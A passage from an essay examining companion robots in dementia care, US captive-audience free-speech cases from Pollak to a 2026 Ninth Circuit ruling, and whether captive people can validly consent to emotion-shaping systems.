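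The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper reply that there is no deception, because deception requires an intention to create a false belief, and PARO can comfort people who never take it for a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey answer that false beliefs can arise without anyone intending them. Baby dolls are made for children, but many people with dementia who receive one as therapy come to believe it is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some are ready to give up their beds so it can sleep.

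Residents given dolls do not always know what they are holding, but some people who use companion machines plainly know what they are talking to. Marvin Marcus, an 83-year-old who talks to Meela about sport, told CBS News that he used to insist on calling it "it" and now says "she". But he also joked that people's eyes glaze over when he goes into detail, and that Meela has no eyes. It is less clear whether the Sydney resident who called the companion a "lovely lady" knew it was a machine. Moyle's team measured attention, mood and agitation but not what people believed, so even this large trial cannot show how many were fooled.

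LeadingAge, an association of care providers, recommends telling older people clearly and consistently when they are dealing with AI. Staff would have to keep reminding someone who forgets. If the reminder upset her every time, they would face the same problem as with the widow's question.

A different reply, in *Does Humanness Matter*, is that nurses sometimes fake warmth too, and their patients still feel well cared for. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks comfort requires sincere feeling from the caregiver. But a nurse who fakes a smile can still notice a swollen ankle or take a complaint to the manager. Sparrow and Sparrow also argue that having a say in one's life partly means having another human being take one's wishes seriously, which a machine does not provide by carrying out an instruction.

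### Whether machines displace people

Sparrow and Sparrow's economic argument does not depend on residents being deceived. For some frail people, the only regular company is the staff who wash them or clean their rooms. Staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes when Sparrow and Sparrow were writing, and the two expected managers to use robots to cut those costs, whatever the designers intended.

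Small studies have found mixed effects of social robots on residents' conversations. Okabe, Sakane and colleagues (2025), in *Mood and behavioural effects of social robots in conversation situations*, compared conversations between nursing-home residents and staff with and without aibo, a robot dog. The conversations improved people's mood more when aibo was there, but staff spoke less, residents spoke no more, and the talk was shallower. *Artificial intelligence-enabled social robots for facilitating social interactions in patients with dementia* includes a four-day study in which residents' conversations with one another rose from an average of 1.5 to 10.3 after a talking robot arrived.

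Neither study lasted long enough to show how managers would change staff schedules. Moyle and colleagues say that PARO should not replace staff time, and a home could easily check whether it does by recording hours of human contact before and after buying one. Sparrow and Sparrow propose asking older people, after they have heard from both roboticists and critics. They insist that the choice should include realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from a person, because almost anyone would prefer a robot to nothing.

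### The rule against chemical restraint

American law already restricts the use of drugs to quieten nursing home residents. Homes that take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, must meet the standards in eCFR's *Requirements for States and Long Term Care Facilities*. These give residents a right to be free from chemical restraints "imposed for purposes of discipline or convenience" and not required to treat medical symptoms.

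The inspectors' manual defines a chemical restraint as a drug and explains that it may not be used for discipline or convenience. Discipline means punishing a resident, and convenience means giving an unnecessary medication that subdues the resident or makes them less work for staff. In one of the manual's examples, a resident resists a bath and pinches a carer, and staff sedate the resident before the next bath without trying to find out why they resisted.

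An unnecessary drug that subdues a resident is a restraint even if staff did not intend that effect. The same is true of a drug that began as proper treatment but continued after the symptom had gone. Even a drug approved for the symptom can count as a restraint if staff should have tried a safer method first. Homes must also try to reduce psychotropic drugs gradually, unless there is a medical reason not to. If a drug leaves a resident sleepy or withdrawn for a long time and nobody deals with it, inspectors must record at least actual harm.

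### Would the same reasoning cover mood control?

Suppose a care home dims its lounge and plays slow music every day at five, when residents grow restless and two carers are looking after thirty people. The residents settle, and the carers can finish their paperwork. If the home had used a pill to calm residents without a medical need, it would have broken the rule.

The current rule does not cover the lounge, because light and music are not drugs. The manual even requires homes to try non-drug approaches first, unless there is a medical reason not to. The wider regulation also protects residents' dignity and forbids abuse, but these general rights give a home little guidance about its lighting. Whether the ban on chemical restraint should extend to mood control therefore depends on the ban's purpose.

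There are good reasons to treat psychotropic drugs and comforting machines differently. The drugs can cause confusion, falls and hip fractures, and they raise the risk of death in older people with dementia. The manual gives priority to other methods because they are less dangerous. Nothing in the PARO trials resembles sedation, and an effect of 0.12 on agitation is too small to amount to restraint. Most comfort is also convenient for staff. A resident who has stopped weeping needs less attention, and it would be absurd to forbid staff to console her just because it saves them time.

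Physical danger is only part of the reason for the rule. The manual also lists withdrawal from social life and loss of autonomy and dignity among the harms of a drug given for convenience, and an effective enough lighting programme could cause those too. Sedating the resident who pinches is objectionable partly because nobody asked what was wrong with the bath, and the same objection applies if a machine calms her into complying. Calling the purpose medical would not answer that objection, although it can change which law applies, as it does under the EU's AI Act.

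The procedure carries over to machines better than the ban does. The manual describes proper behavioural interventions as individualised and aimed at understanding distress as well as relieving it. A robot seal could qualify if staff offered it to a particular woman who weeps after her daughter leaves, once they had checked that she was not in pain. The five o'clock programme would not, because it treats thirty people when only some are restless, and nobody has looked for a cause. Just as staff must try to reduce a drug, they could switch the programme off for a week now and then to find out whether residents still need it.

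Inspection would be the hardest part of drug oversight to copy. If a drug makes a resident drowsy, an inspector can find the prescription on file and the name of the person who signed it. But an inspector who visits a lounge full of people who have gone quiet under a warm light may see only a pleasant room.

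## The captive-audience doctrine, from streetcar radio to today

The American rule on chemical restraint covers only drugs, but in 1952 the US Supreme Court considered whether passengers on streetcars and buses in Washington, D.C., had to put up with loudspeaker music that was said to improve their mood. The passengers who objected lost. The case, *Public Utilities Commission v. Pollak*, helped start the captive-audience doctrine, a line of free-speech cases in which judges let governments limit some speech because unwilling listeners cannot avoid it.

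### Music as you ride

In March 1948 the Capital Transit Company tried playing radio programmes in a streetcar and a bus, and 92% of the passengers it polled wanted them to continue. The company then let Washington Transit Radio install receivers in its vehicles. The radio firm paid $6 a month per vehicle, plus an amount that depended on advertising income. By October 1949 it had installed 212 receivers, typically with six loudspeakers per vehicle, placed so that passengers heard the programme about equally well wherever they sat. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the programmes were 90% music, 5% news, weather and civic announcements, and 5% advertising.

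Capital Transit was a private company, but Congress had given it a near-monopoly on public transport in the city, so a passenger who hated the music could seldom take a rival's bus.

After some passengers protested, the city's Public Utilities Commission held hearings. Drivers and streetcar operators said they thought the music tended to keep passengers "in a better mood" and simplified operations. The Commission agreed that the radio created goodwill and improved the conditions of travel. Capital Transit therefore had much the same motives as the shuttle's employer: happier passengers, less trouble for staff and better public relations. It also had advertising income to gain. The evidence about mood was thin, consisting of the staff's impressions.

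The Commission also relied on a survey from October 1949, in which interviewers questioned randomly selected passengers aboard vehicles with radios.

| Passenger's answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In favour of the radio | 76.3% |
| Didn't care | 13.9% |
| Didn't know | 3.2% |
| Not in favour, but would accept the majority's wish | 3.6% |
| Firmly opposed | 3.0% |

The first three rows add up to the 93.4% whom the Commission described as not opposed. The figure for firm opposition is less reliable. Interviewers asked people who disliked the radio whether they would still object if most passengers wanted it, and more than half said they would not. Their answers reflect their willingness to defer to others as well as their dislike of the radio. Still, most passengers evidently enjoyed the radio or did not mind it, and on a bus carrying 50 people, one or two would have firmly objected.

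Objectors at the hearings complained that they could not think, read or chat, that the noise was unbearable, and that the practice would lead to "thought control".

### Freedom of attention

Two passengers, Pollak and Martin, appealed the Commission's decision, and in 1951 a federal appeals court agreed with them. Edgerton (1951) wrote for the court in *Pollak et al. v. Public Utilities Commission of the District of Columbia* that passengers had once been free to read, talk, meditate or relax, and that the broadcasts had replaced "freedom of attention with forced listening".

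Edgerton quoted the industry's sales material. The radio station advertised a "guaranteed audience", and people in the trade already called the passengers a "captive audience". In a brochure, the national company promised advertisers that the equipment would raise the volume by about 25% for commercials, although a witness testified that the difference was hardly noticeable.

Most passengers enjoyed the broadcasts, but Edgerton reasoned that a majority cannot vote away a minority's constitutional rights. The ruling covered advertisements and announcements, and left open whether occasional music alone would be lawful. Edgerton also assumed that the First Amendment's protection of speech does not cover advertising, but the Supreme Court has held since 1976 that it does.

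### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court. Justice Harold Burton wrote for the majority that the First and Fifth Amendments restrict the federal government, not private companies. The Court was willing to assume that the government was involved, mainly because the Commission had investigated the radio, held hearings and let it continue.

On free speech, Burton noted that the Commission had not found substantial interference with conversation, and that nobody had made a substantial claim of "objectionable propaganda". The passengers argued mainly that the radio invaded their privacy and so violated the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take away liberty without due process of law. Burton replied that people have less privacy on a bus than at home, because passengers have to make allowances for each other. Letting one objector silence the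 radio would override both the other passengers and a regulator that had heard the evidence. He compared the choice to moving a bus stop for the benefit of most passengers over the protests of a few. He also reasoned that if music with advertisements was lawful, music alone was too.

The bus-stop comparison is not very convincing. A stop has to go somewhere, so any choice inconveniences somebody, but a bus can run in silence. The majority was more convincing in refusing to give every passenger a veto, because a single objector could then stop a company from playing music that nearly everyone aboard enjoyed.

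Burton treated the passengers' better mood as part of the evidence that the radio improved the service. His opinion does not discuss whether a company might wrong passengers by changing their mood without asking them, and he accepted the survey in place of any individual's consent.

Justice Hugo Black agreed that the music was lawful, but thought that broadcasting news, speeches, views or propaganda to the passengers would violate the First Amendment. This distinction is easy to apply and reflects a reasonable fear of official propaganda, but it assumes that music doesn't affect people's opinions. If Russell is right that people often attribute a good feeling to whatever is in front of them, cheerful music alone could improve passengers' opinion of the transit company.

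Justice Felix Frankfurter recused himself from the case because he felt too strongly about the radio, "as a victim of the practice in controversy". He explained that judges should stand aside when feelings they are not aware of might sway them. Passengers could be swayed in the same way, but they had to take the bus and could not withdraw as he did.

Justice William Douglas dissented. He wrote that passengers board a streetcar voluntarily in one sense, but thousands of them have no other practical way to travel, and compulsion from circumstances "can be as real as compulsion which comes from a command". He added that people can switch off a radio at home or walk out of a restaurant, but on a streetcar they can only listen or try not to.

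Douglas accepted that passengers must tolerate the noise of a crowd, and objected only to intrusions beyond the ordinary risks of travel. He also feared that a government that could impose a harmless programme could later impose a political one. Much of the dissent is about ideas and propaganda, but Douglas said that the purpose of a broadcast makes no difference to privacy, and that music one official finds soothing may offend somebody else. His was the only Supreme Court opinion in the case that would have protected passengers from music with no message.

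### What governments may do for unwilling listeners

In *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), three years before *Pollak*, the Supreme Court upheld a city's ban on loud and raucous sound trucks. Justice Stanley Reed wrote that someone in the street can refuse a pamphlet but is "practically helpless" against a loudspeaker. Edgerton found it paradoxical that a city could silence a political speech that passers-by would hear for a few minutes, yet a transit company could play advertisements to passengers for a whole journey.

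Burton wrote in a footnote that *Kovacs* had allowed a city to restrict amplified sound, but it did not follow that a city would violate anyone's rights by allowing such sound. The later cases mostly concern whether a government may protect unwilling listeners, and very rarely whether it must.

In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Court upheld a law that let residents refuse sexually provocative mail. According to an article on the labour law blog OnLabor, the Court held that a sender's right to communicate stops at the mailbox of someone who does not want the message. The resident decided what was unwelcome, so the government did not have to judge the mail.

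The Court gave unwilling audiences much less protection in *Cohen v. California* (1971). In a Los Angeles courthouse, Paul Cohen had worn a jacket with an obscenity about the military draft. The Court reversed his conviction because offended people could look away. It said governments could shield unwilling people in public only where speech invaded "substantial privacy interests" in an "essentially intolerable manner".

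The Court returned to public transport in *Lehman v. City of Shaker Heights* (1974). Harry Lehman, a candidate for the Ohio legislature, wanted to advertise inside the city's rapid-transit cars. The city refused all political advertising but accepted advertisements from cigarette companies, banks, liquor companies and churches. The Court ruled against Lehman by five votes to four.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for four of the five, reasoned that the city was running a business and could choose which advertisements to carry. He found sensible grounds for refusing political ones, including lost revenue, the appearance of favouritism and "the risk of imposing upon a captive audience". On the last point he quoted Douglas's dissent from *Pollak*, but he also relied on the *Pollak* majority and compared the choice of advertisements to setting fares or moving bus stops. Judges let Capital Transit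 play music and Shaker Heights refuse political advertisements on much the same ground, that such decisions should be left to the people who ran the service.

Douglas supplied the fifth vote and went further than the other four. He thought the riders' right to be free from forced intrusions prevented the city from opening its vehicles to political messages at all. He added that commercial advertisements could intrude just as much, but nobody in the case had complained about those. The four dissenters thought a city that sells space to some advertisers may not turn others away because of what they want to say.

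### The two questions courts ask

Corbin, in *The First Amendment Right Against Compelled Listening* (2009), draws two questions from these cases: can the listener readily avoid the message, and is it fair to make them avoid it? People are a captive audience only if the answer to both is no.

Courts usually treat sights as avoidable and sounds as unavoidable. In a 1994 case about protests outside an abortion clinic, the Supreme Court upheld limits on noise that patients could hear inside but struck down limits on signs they could see, because it is easier for a clinic to close its curtains than for a patient to block out noise. Courts also give listeners more protection when a speaker follows them after they have declined to listen.

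The law is less clear on whether people must hear something once before they can object to it. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Court let the Federal Communications Commission restrict indecent language on daytime radio. The majority rejected the argument that offended listeners could turn the radio off, comparing it to telling the victim of an assault to run away after the first blow.

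The answer to the second question depends heavily on place. People should not have to leave home to escape a message. The Court has also been sympathetic to patients in medical facilities and, in *Lehman*, to commuters. Two federal appeals courts have treated people waiting in welfare offices as captive. Judges disagree about funerals and churches.

Sound in the shuttle easily passes the first test, unless riders have headphones. The ceiling light is a harder case. Judges who assumed that people can avoid what they see were thinking of jackets and placards, but riders can't look away from light that fills a cabin. A judge who asked only whether the influence was visual would wrongly conclude that riders could avoid it.

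The second question may favour care-home residents more than anyone else in this field. Corbin quotes the Supreme Court's description of the home as "the last citadel of the tired, the weary, and the sick", which fits a care home unusually well because the residents live there and many are also patients. However, they share the lounge with other people, and the *Pollak* majority would presumably have expected them to make allowances there. A resident would have a better argument about the light in her own bedroom than about the light in the lounge.

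These questions do not produce consistent answers. Strauss (1991), in *Redefining the Captive Audience Doctrine*, asks why people in the courthouse could look away from Cohen's jacket when riders in Shaker Heights supposedly could not look away from a placard. Corbin replies that the people in the courthouse could also walk away. Corbin also reports that Strauss distinguishes a right to repose from a right to be free from offence, which courts tend to treat as a single privacy interest. Strauss would protect repose outside the home as well as in it. Repose matters more for emotion-shaping systems, because soothing music can spoil a rider's peace and quiet without offending anyone.

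### Pupils who could technically stay away

Douglas's streetcar passengers could not get off between stops. In *Lee v. Weisman* (1992), the Supreme Court recognised a less physical kind of pressure. A state school in Providence, Rhode Island, had invited a rabbi to say prayers at its graduation ceremony. Attendance was officially voluntary, but Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that a teenager could not realistically miss her own graduation. Once there, he wrote, she would feel pressure from the school and her classmates to stand or at least keep a respectful silence. The Court ruled against the school by five votes to four.

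*Lee* rests on the constitutional ban on establishing a religion, which American courts enforce especially strictly in state schools, so it would not stop a school from playing calming music. But it shows why people who are free to leave may still be captive. A pupil who refused a headband like those in Jinhua, or took hers off halfway through a lesson, would do so in front of the whole class.

Judges have also used the idea of a captive audience to let schools restrict what pupils say to one another. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed a school to bar a T-shirt that condemned homosexuality. The majority was concerned about verbal attacks on vulnerable teenagers. Judge Alex Kozinski, who dissented, would have required the school to show that the shirt was likely to lead to violence or amounted to severe and pervasive harassment. FindLaw's *Can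 the Government Limit Speech to Protect a Captive Audience* asks whether the majority's reasoning could be confined to schoolchildren. The Supreme Court later vacated the decision as moot, so it is not binding precedent.

### How little the doctrine does outside the home

Bhagwat's *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy* (2025) calls the captive-audience doctrine "more bark than bite", even though it covers commuters, patients and pupils. *Rowan*, *Pacifica* and a 1988 decision that upheld a ban on picketing a particular person's house all involved speech that reached people at home. Bhagwat regards *Lehman* as the only significant precedent outside the home. The city would probably win that case today without relying on the doctrine, because governments now have clear authority to set reasonable limits on speech in spaces they own and have not opened to general debate.

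The Court declined to extend the doctrine in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011). Members of the Westboro Baptist Church had picketed a soldier's funeral with hateful signs, and the soldier's father sued them. The Court ruled 8–1 for the church. It declined to treat the father as a captive audience, even though mourners cannot easily move a funeral to another day. Bhagwat accepts the result because the protest was public and the father saw only the tops of the signs that day.

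Wright argues in *The Captive Audience Doctrine Today* (2025) that the law is fundamentally unclear about how to tell whether an audience is captive, and that judges have not thought carefully about what should follow when it is.

### California's law on compulsory meetings

California tested the doctrine in the workplace in 2024, when it passed Senate Bill 399. The law barred employers from punishing employees who skipped meetings held to share the employer's opinions on religion or politics, including whether to join a union. Employers could still hold the meetings, but they had to pay employees who skipped them while on shift. The penalty was $500 per employee for each violation, and employees could also sue.

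Three business groups challenged the law. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Daniel Calabretta of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California acknowledged the state's interest in protecting employees but issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the case continues. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction on 29 October 2026, in an opinion by Judge Tallman (*California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, 2026).

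California argued that the law regulated retaliation, which is conduct, and not speech. The panel disagreed because the law depended on the content of speech. An employer could lawfully discipline someone for missing a meeting about sales targets but not for missing one about an election. The law also singled out one kind of speaker, because it applied only when employers gave their own opinions.

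These features triggered strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. To pass, a state must show that its law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest. California argued that its compelling interest was protecting a captive audience.

The panel replied that the Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit had used the idea of captive audiences only where the government manages its own property, as with the advertisements in *Lehman*, or where a rule limits the time, place or manner of speech regardless of its content, as with loudspeakers. It said neither court had treated captivity as a compelling interest that could justify a content-based limit on private speech in a private setting. Bruenig (2026) explains the reasoning step by step in *10/30/2026*, an issue of the labour-law newsletter NLRB Edge.

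In *Pacifica*, the Supreme Court allowed a content-based limit on a private broadcaster, which is slightly awkward for the panel. But the case concerned broadcasts into people's homes, and the Court did not apply strict scrutiny. The panel's description of the law seems accurate, though it is rather unfavourable to anyone who wants the law to develop.

The ruling is not final. The panel decided that the business groups were likely to win on free speech, and did not reach their argument that federal labour law overrides the California statute. By early December 2026 there seemed to be no news reports of a petition for rehearing. Several other states have similar laws. Ryan (2026) reported for Law360 in March that recent decisions by the Supreme Court and a federal judge in Connecticut had left the state bans in place for the time being.

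### The argument from economic dependence

Calabretta had written that employees in a compulsory meeting are not captive in the same sense as someone riding a bus. In the OnLabor article, written before the appeal, a Harvard law student responds that workers whom an employer can dismiss at any time risk their income by walking out of a meeting, much as passengers risk injury by stepping off a moving bus. The student calls this dependence on the employer a subtler but equally coercive form of captivity.

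The article then uses *Lehman* to argue against the employers. Commuters are captive because they have to get to work. If the law can spare them political messages on the way, the student asks, why should it not spare them the same messages at work?

This is persuasive as a description of people's lives. It follows Douglas's point about compulsion from circumstances and matches what some monitored workers told Roemmich and colleagues about signing consent forms. American law already treats workers as a kind of captive audience in one respect. Employers must prevent harassing speech that creates a hostile workplace, and Corbin suggests this duty makes sense as protection for people who cannot easily leave.

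The argument is weaker as a matter of precedent. The OnLabor article describes protecting commuters as a compelling interest, but Blackmun called the city's aims only "reasonable legislative objectives", a much lower standard. Shaker Heights was also deciding what to display in its own vehicles, while California was telling private employers which meetings they could make mandatory, based on the subject.

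A state that relied on workers' dependence alone could also justify regulating almost anything an employer said, because nearly every instruction at work reaches someone who needs the wage. California tried to avoid that problem by limiting its law to speech about politics and religion, but that limit made the law content-based.

### Proposals for a better rule

Corbin proposes a First Amendment right against compelled listening. It would restrict governments, while the existing doctrine mostly helps them restrict private speakers. A strict version would apply whenever the state imposes its message on a captive audience. A looser one would allow factual, secular information that helps people make their own decisions. Corbin tests the right on mandatory counselling before an abortion and on state-required workplace diversity training.

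Bhagwat points out that such a right would need limits. Governments already make people listen to safety announcements on aircraft and to workplace training. Bhagwat accepts Corbin's case for a right against the state but thinks it leaves out the harder problem of private speakers with unwilling audiences.

His answer is to let listeners object for themselves. A government could create a simple way for people to say they want to be left alone, and penalise speakers who continue anyway. Because the listener chooses, officials could not use the rule to suppress ideas they dislike. Away from home, the request would lapse after a time, perhaps an hour or two in a conversation, in case the person changes their mind.

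Bhagwat's proposal would not cover speech that also reaches willing listeners, because one objector could then silence it for everyone. A rider who objected to the shuttle's cabin loudspeakers would therefore lose, just as Pollak lost to the wishes of the majority. The same rider could have a speaker in their own headrest turned off, because it reaches nobody else. The proposal also requires a clear and unambiguous request to stop the speech. Many people with advanced dementia could not make one, although a resident who pushes a talking robot away has arguably done so.

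Wright proposes that judges ask whether speakers show their audience "minimal civil respect". This test might help with a voice that nags or belittles people. It is less clear how a judge would apply it to a warm, courteous voice that an operator uses to discourage complaints. The answer would depend largely on whether respect requires being honest about the voice's purpose as well as being polite.

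### Public and private operators

A rider's constitutional protection depends more on who owns the bus than on how hard it is for her to leave. State schools, city transit systems and publicly run care homes are parts of government, so the Constitution limits what they do to the people in their charge. Riders on a private employer's shuttle have no First Amendment claim against the employer. In *Pollak* the Court treated a private company's radio as a constitutional matter only because a public regulator had formally reviewed and approved it. Few mood-lighting systems are likely to go through a similar review.

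Private operators can also bring constitutional challenges against laws that protect their captive audiences, as the employers in *Bonta* did. If a state passed a law to protect the shuttle's riders, the shuttle's owner could challenge it the same way, while the riders would have no constitutional right to any protection.

Riders would have trouble with *Pollak* even if they sued a public operator. The Supreme Court has never overruled it, and it is the decision that deals most directly with mood. A city that played soothing music on its buses could cite it, particularly if the city had held hearings and most passengers approved.

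### Messages and moods

Judges developed the doctrine for people who notice a message and object to it. The majority in *Pollak* considered whether the broadcasts were propaganda, Justice Black distinguished music from opinions, and *Bonta* concerned employers' views about politics and religion. An AI system that shapes emotions may not convey a message.

Edgerton's "freedom of attention" fits the problem better, because it protects what people do with their minds and not only what they believe. It would cover music that keeps a rider from reading. But a slow change in the colour of the light leaves her free to read, and she may not notice it. People in one of the driving experiments often failed to notice the coloured light. People who don't notice an influence cannot look away from it, complain to a regulator or ask to be left alone.

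Douglas ended his dissent by describing privacy as a deterrent to anyone who would "control men's minds". A court could build on that phrase to protect people from hidden changes to their mood, but it would have to start from a dissent more than 70 years old.

### Which limits might survive a challenge

The cases above concerned radio, mail, signs, clothing and meetings, so we can only infer how courts would treat a law on emotion-shaping systems. But the reasoning in *Kovacs* and *Bonta* suggests that courts would be more likely to uphold some kinds of limit than others.

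A cap on loudness is probably the safest limit. It applies equally to music, advertisements and service announcements, so nobody has to examine what the operator said. Courts review such rules less strictly than content-based ones, although a rule must still leave the speaker other ways to reach people. Limits on brightness or hours of operation should be defensible for the same reason, as should a requirement that each seat have its own volume control.

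Limits on sensing also have a good chance of surviving a free-speech challenge. A law that forbids cameras to estimate riders' emotions, as the EU forbids most emotion inference at work, would leave the operator free to say whatever it likes. The main threat to such a law is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs. An operator could argue that emotion data are information too, and that a state's dislike of how companies use them in their messages does not justify restricting them. This argument would be stronger against a law that banned only persuasive uses of the data than against one that banned everyone from collecting them. Even if a limit on sensing were upheld, it would not affect an operator that played slow music at the same time every evening without measuring anyone's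 emotions.

A ban on particular content is the most likely to fail. If a state prohibited recorded messages that encourage riders to feel loyal to their employer, an inspector would have to listen to each message and decide its purpose, much as with the meetings in *Bonta*, and the law would probably face strict scrutiny. A right to switch off all recorded speech would avoid that problem, but legislators would surely want to exempt safety announcements, and that exemption might make the law depend on content.

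Lighting could be easier to regulate than speech or music. Courts treat conduct as expression only if "the likelihood was great" that viewers would understand the message, a Supreme Court phrase that Bhagwat quotes. A red light that warns riders to sit down would meet that test, but a ceiling light that calms them without their noticing probably would not, because it carries no message. A state could then regulate the light much as it regulates a vehicle's heating or ventilation, and the operator would have little basis to object on free-speech grounds.

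## Whether people who cannot leave can consent

An employer could try to prevent complaints about the shuttle's lights by asking riders to consent to the lights. Consent makes many acts acceptable that would otherwise be wrong. For example, a patient's consent makes an operation ordinary medicine rather than battery.

But people can say yes without giving valid consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes valid consent as sufficiently informed and voluntary, and given by someone with sufficient capacity to decide. When the influence goes on for months, people must also be able to withdraw their consent, since a rider who agreed to the music in March may hate it by May.

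### What people need to know

A rider who agrees to "cabin comfort features" has agreed to little, because the phrase doesn't explain what the system does. To consent, she would need to know that cameras estimate her feelings, that software changes the light and sound to calm her, why her employer wants her calm, who sees the readings, and what happens if she refuses. She should also be able to accept or refuse the measuring and the shaping separately, because she might welcome slower music but not want a record of her face.

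Operators have a motive to be vague, since people may respond less to the light if they know what it is for. Even an operator who wants to be open cannot list every action a learning system will take, because the software has yet to discover some of them. The operator can still disclose the target state and the range of changes the system is allowed to make.

Facebook's emotional contagion experiment is the best-known case of a company treating very little information as enough for consent. The experiment altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for one week in January 2012 (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*, 2014). It withheld some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being withheld, depending on the user. Two control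 groups had posts withheld at random.

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The largest effect size was 0.02, a tenth of what researchers usually call small. The study counted words, not feelings, so some users may just have matched the tone around them. Kramer and colleagues replied that even a tiny effect would change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on a network of that size.

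According to the article, users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Forbes then reported that Facebook had added the word "research" to the policy four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had already collected the data. In July 2014 the journal published an expression of concern. Its editors accepted that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on research, but worried that users had not properly consented or been given a chance to opt out.

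The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended such experiments. Companies constantly change what all their users see without studying how the changes affect them, and Meyer thought it odd to object more when a company first tests a change on some users. This is a fair defence of testing, but it does not show that users consented to either the test or the untested change.

In October 2014 Facebook announced closer internal review of research on sensitive subjects or particular groups, a review panel of senior staff, and training for its engineers. It did not promise to ask users for permission before each experiment. Users had always been free to close their accounts, but people who don't know about an influence can't decide to leave because of it.

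### Whether people are able to decide

Capacity to consent is the ability to understand the relevant information and use it to reach a decision. A care-home resident with dementia may have the capacity to choose between two songs but not to consent to a year-long lighting programme.

Emotion-shaping systems also change the mood in which people answer questions about them, a problem few medical treatments share. If the employer asks riders for their opinion of the system at the end of a soothing trip, the calm itself may raise their approval. Riders who answer before the system starts, or after a week without it, give better evidence of what they think.

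Years of exposure can change what people want. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) argues that some preferences formed under unjust social pressure can support effective consent and others cannot, depending on the exact mechanism that produced them. For example, people sometimes come to prefer what they think they can get. A resident who says she likes the amber lamps may have found that they suit her, or may have stopped wanting anything the home does not offer.

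### Choosing when the alternatives are bad

Of the conditions for consent, captivity most directly threatens voluntariness. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz set out three conditions people need to run their own lives. Davradou and Wood's *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (2000) lists them as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

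Raz illustrates the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit and cannot get out. He has enough food, but can decide only trivial things, such as when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall uses the example to argue that bad luck can deprive people of autonomy even if nobody coerces them. A shuttle that let riders choose blue or amber light, but never ordinary light, would give them a similarly trivial choice.

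Wall also imagines someone who believes they have several options and happens to pick the only real one. They get what they wanted, but autonomy depends partly on what they could have done if they had chosen differently. If the shuttle's software ran the same programme whichever button riders pressed, even those who pressed "yes" would have lost some autonomy.

Raz was concerned with autonomy over a whole life, and twenty minutes of unwanted music does not ruin that. His test suits a care home better, because the operator controls a resident's surroundings for most of the day.

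Olsaretti's *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply* offers a more exact test for single decisions. A choice is voluntary unless the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. Whether an alternative is acceptable depends on an objective standard of well-being, not on the person's own opinion.

*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) retells two of Olsaretti's examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody stops her from leaving, but she stays only because the journey would kill her, so she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city enclosed by a fence she cannot cross, but she is content and does not want to leave, so she stays voluntarily even though she is not free to go.

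Wendy's example shows that people who cannot leave can still consent. She loves the slow music on the bus and would choose it even if she could get off at any moment, so she agrees to it voluntarily. Her colleague ticks the same box only because he is afraid for his job, which is not consent. To find out which riders agree voluntarily, an employer would have to make it easy and safe to refuse, and then see who still agrees.

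People's beliefs about what will happen if they refuse matter as much as the facts. In one of Colburn's examples, a bank manager opens the safe because she thinks a robber's gun is loaded. She acts non-voluntarily even though the gun is empty. By the same reasoning, staff who expect to be punished for refusing do not consent voluntarily, even if their employer would never punish them. The call-centre workers who signed a form about webcam monitoring believed they would lose their jobs if they refused. Seeing a few colleagues refuse and keep getting good shifts would probably do more to change such a belief than promises in the small print.

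Colburn and Olsaretti disagree about what makes an alternative unacceptable. Colburn counts only serious harm to the person, or to people whose well-being they treat as their own, and only when the loss is more than anyone could reasonably expect them to bear. If moral wrongness also counted, he argues, a strong swimmer who rescues a drowning baby because it would be wrong to walk past would be acting non-voluntarily. Olsaretti replies that the moral character of the options can matter too. For most captive people, the relevant question is how much harm the alternative would do. Having to walk ten minutes to a public bus instead of taking the shuttle is acceptable, but losing the rent money is not.

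### The objection from surgery

People in desperate situations often consent to things, and few people would call their consent worthless. A patient with a burst appendix has no acceptable alternative to surgery. If that made her consent invalid, the surgeon would have to operate without valid consent or let her die.

The LSU Law Center takes the practical view that informed consent means less the more clearly a treatment is necessary. Voluntariness can still matter when more than one treatment is appropriate, because a patient who could not sensibly refuse all of them might have chosen a different one.

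Edmund Henden's *Addiction, Voluntary Choice, and Informed Consent* defends Olsaretti's test against the charge that it is too demanding for medicine. Henden considers a woman who will die of cancer in one month unless she joins a trial, which has unpleasant side effects but would give her a couple of months. He points out that she might find the single month acceptable and simply prefer the trial, in which case her choice is voluntary. This reply does not cover the patient with the burst appendix. Henden also accepts that someone who chooses euthanasia only to escape a lingering and extremely painful death chooses it non-voluntarily.

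A better answer depends on what the person asking for consent does. In *Consent and Living Organ Donation*, Kiener (2020) describes James, whose wife threatens to divorce him and sack him from the family firm unless he donates part of his lungs to their daughter. In one version, the medical team does everything it can to relieve the pressure, fails, and goes ahead at James's request. In another, hospital policy would let the surgeon end the pressure by telling the family that James is not a compatible donor, but the surgeon refuses.

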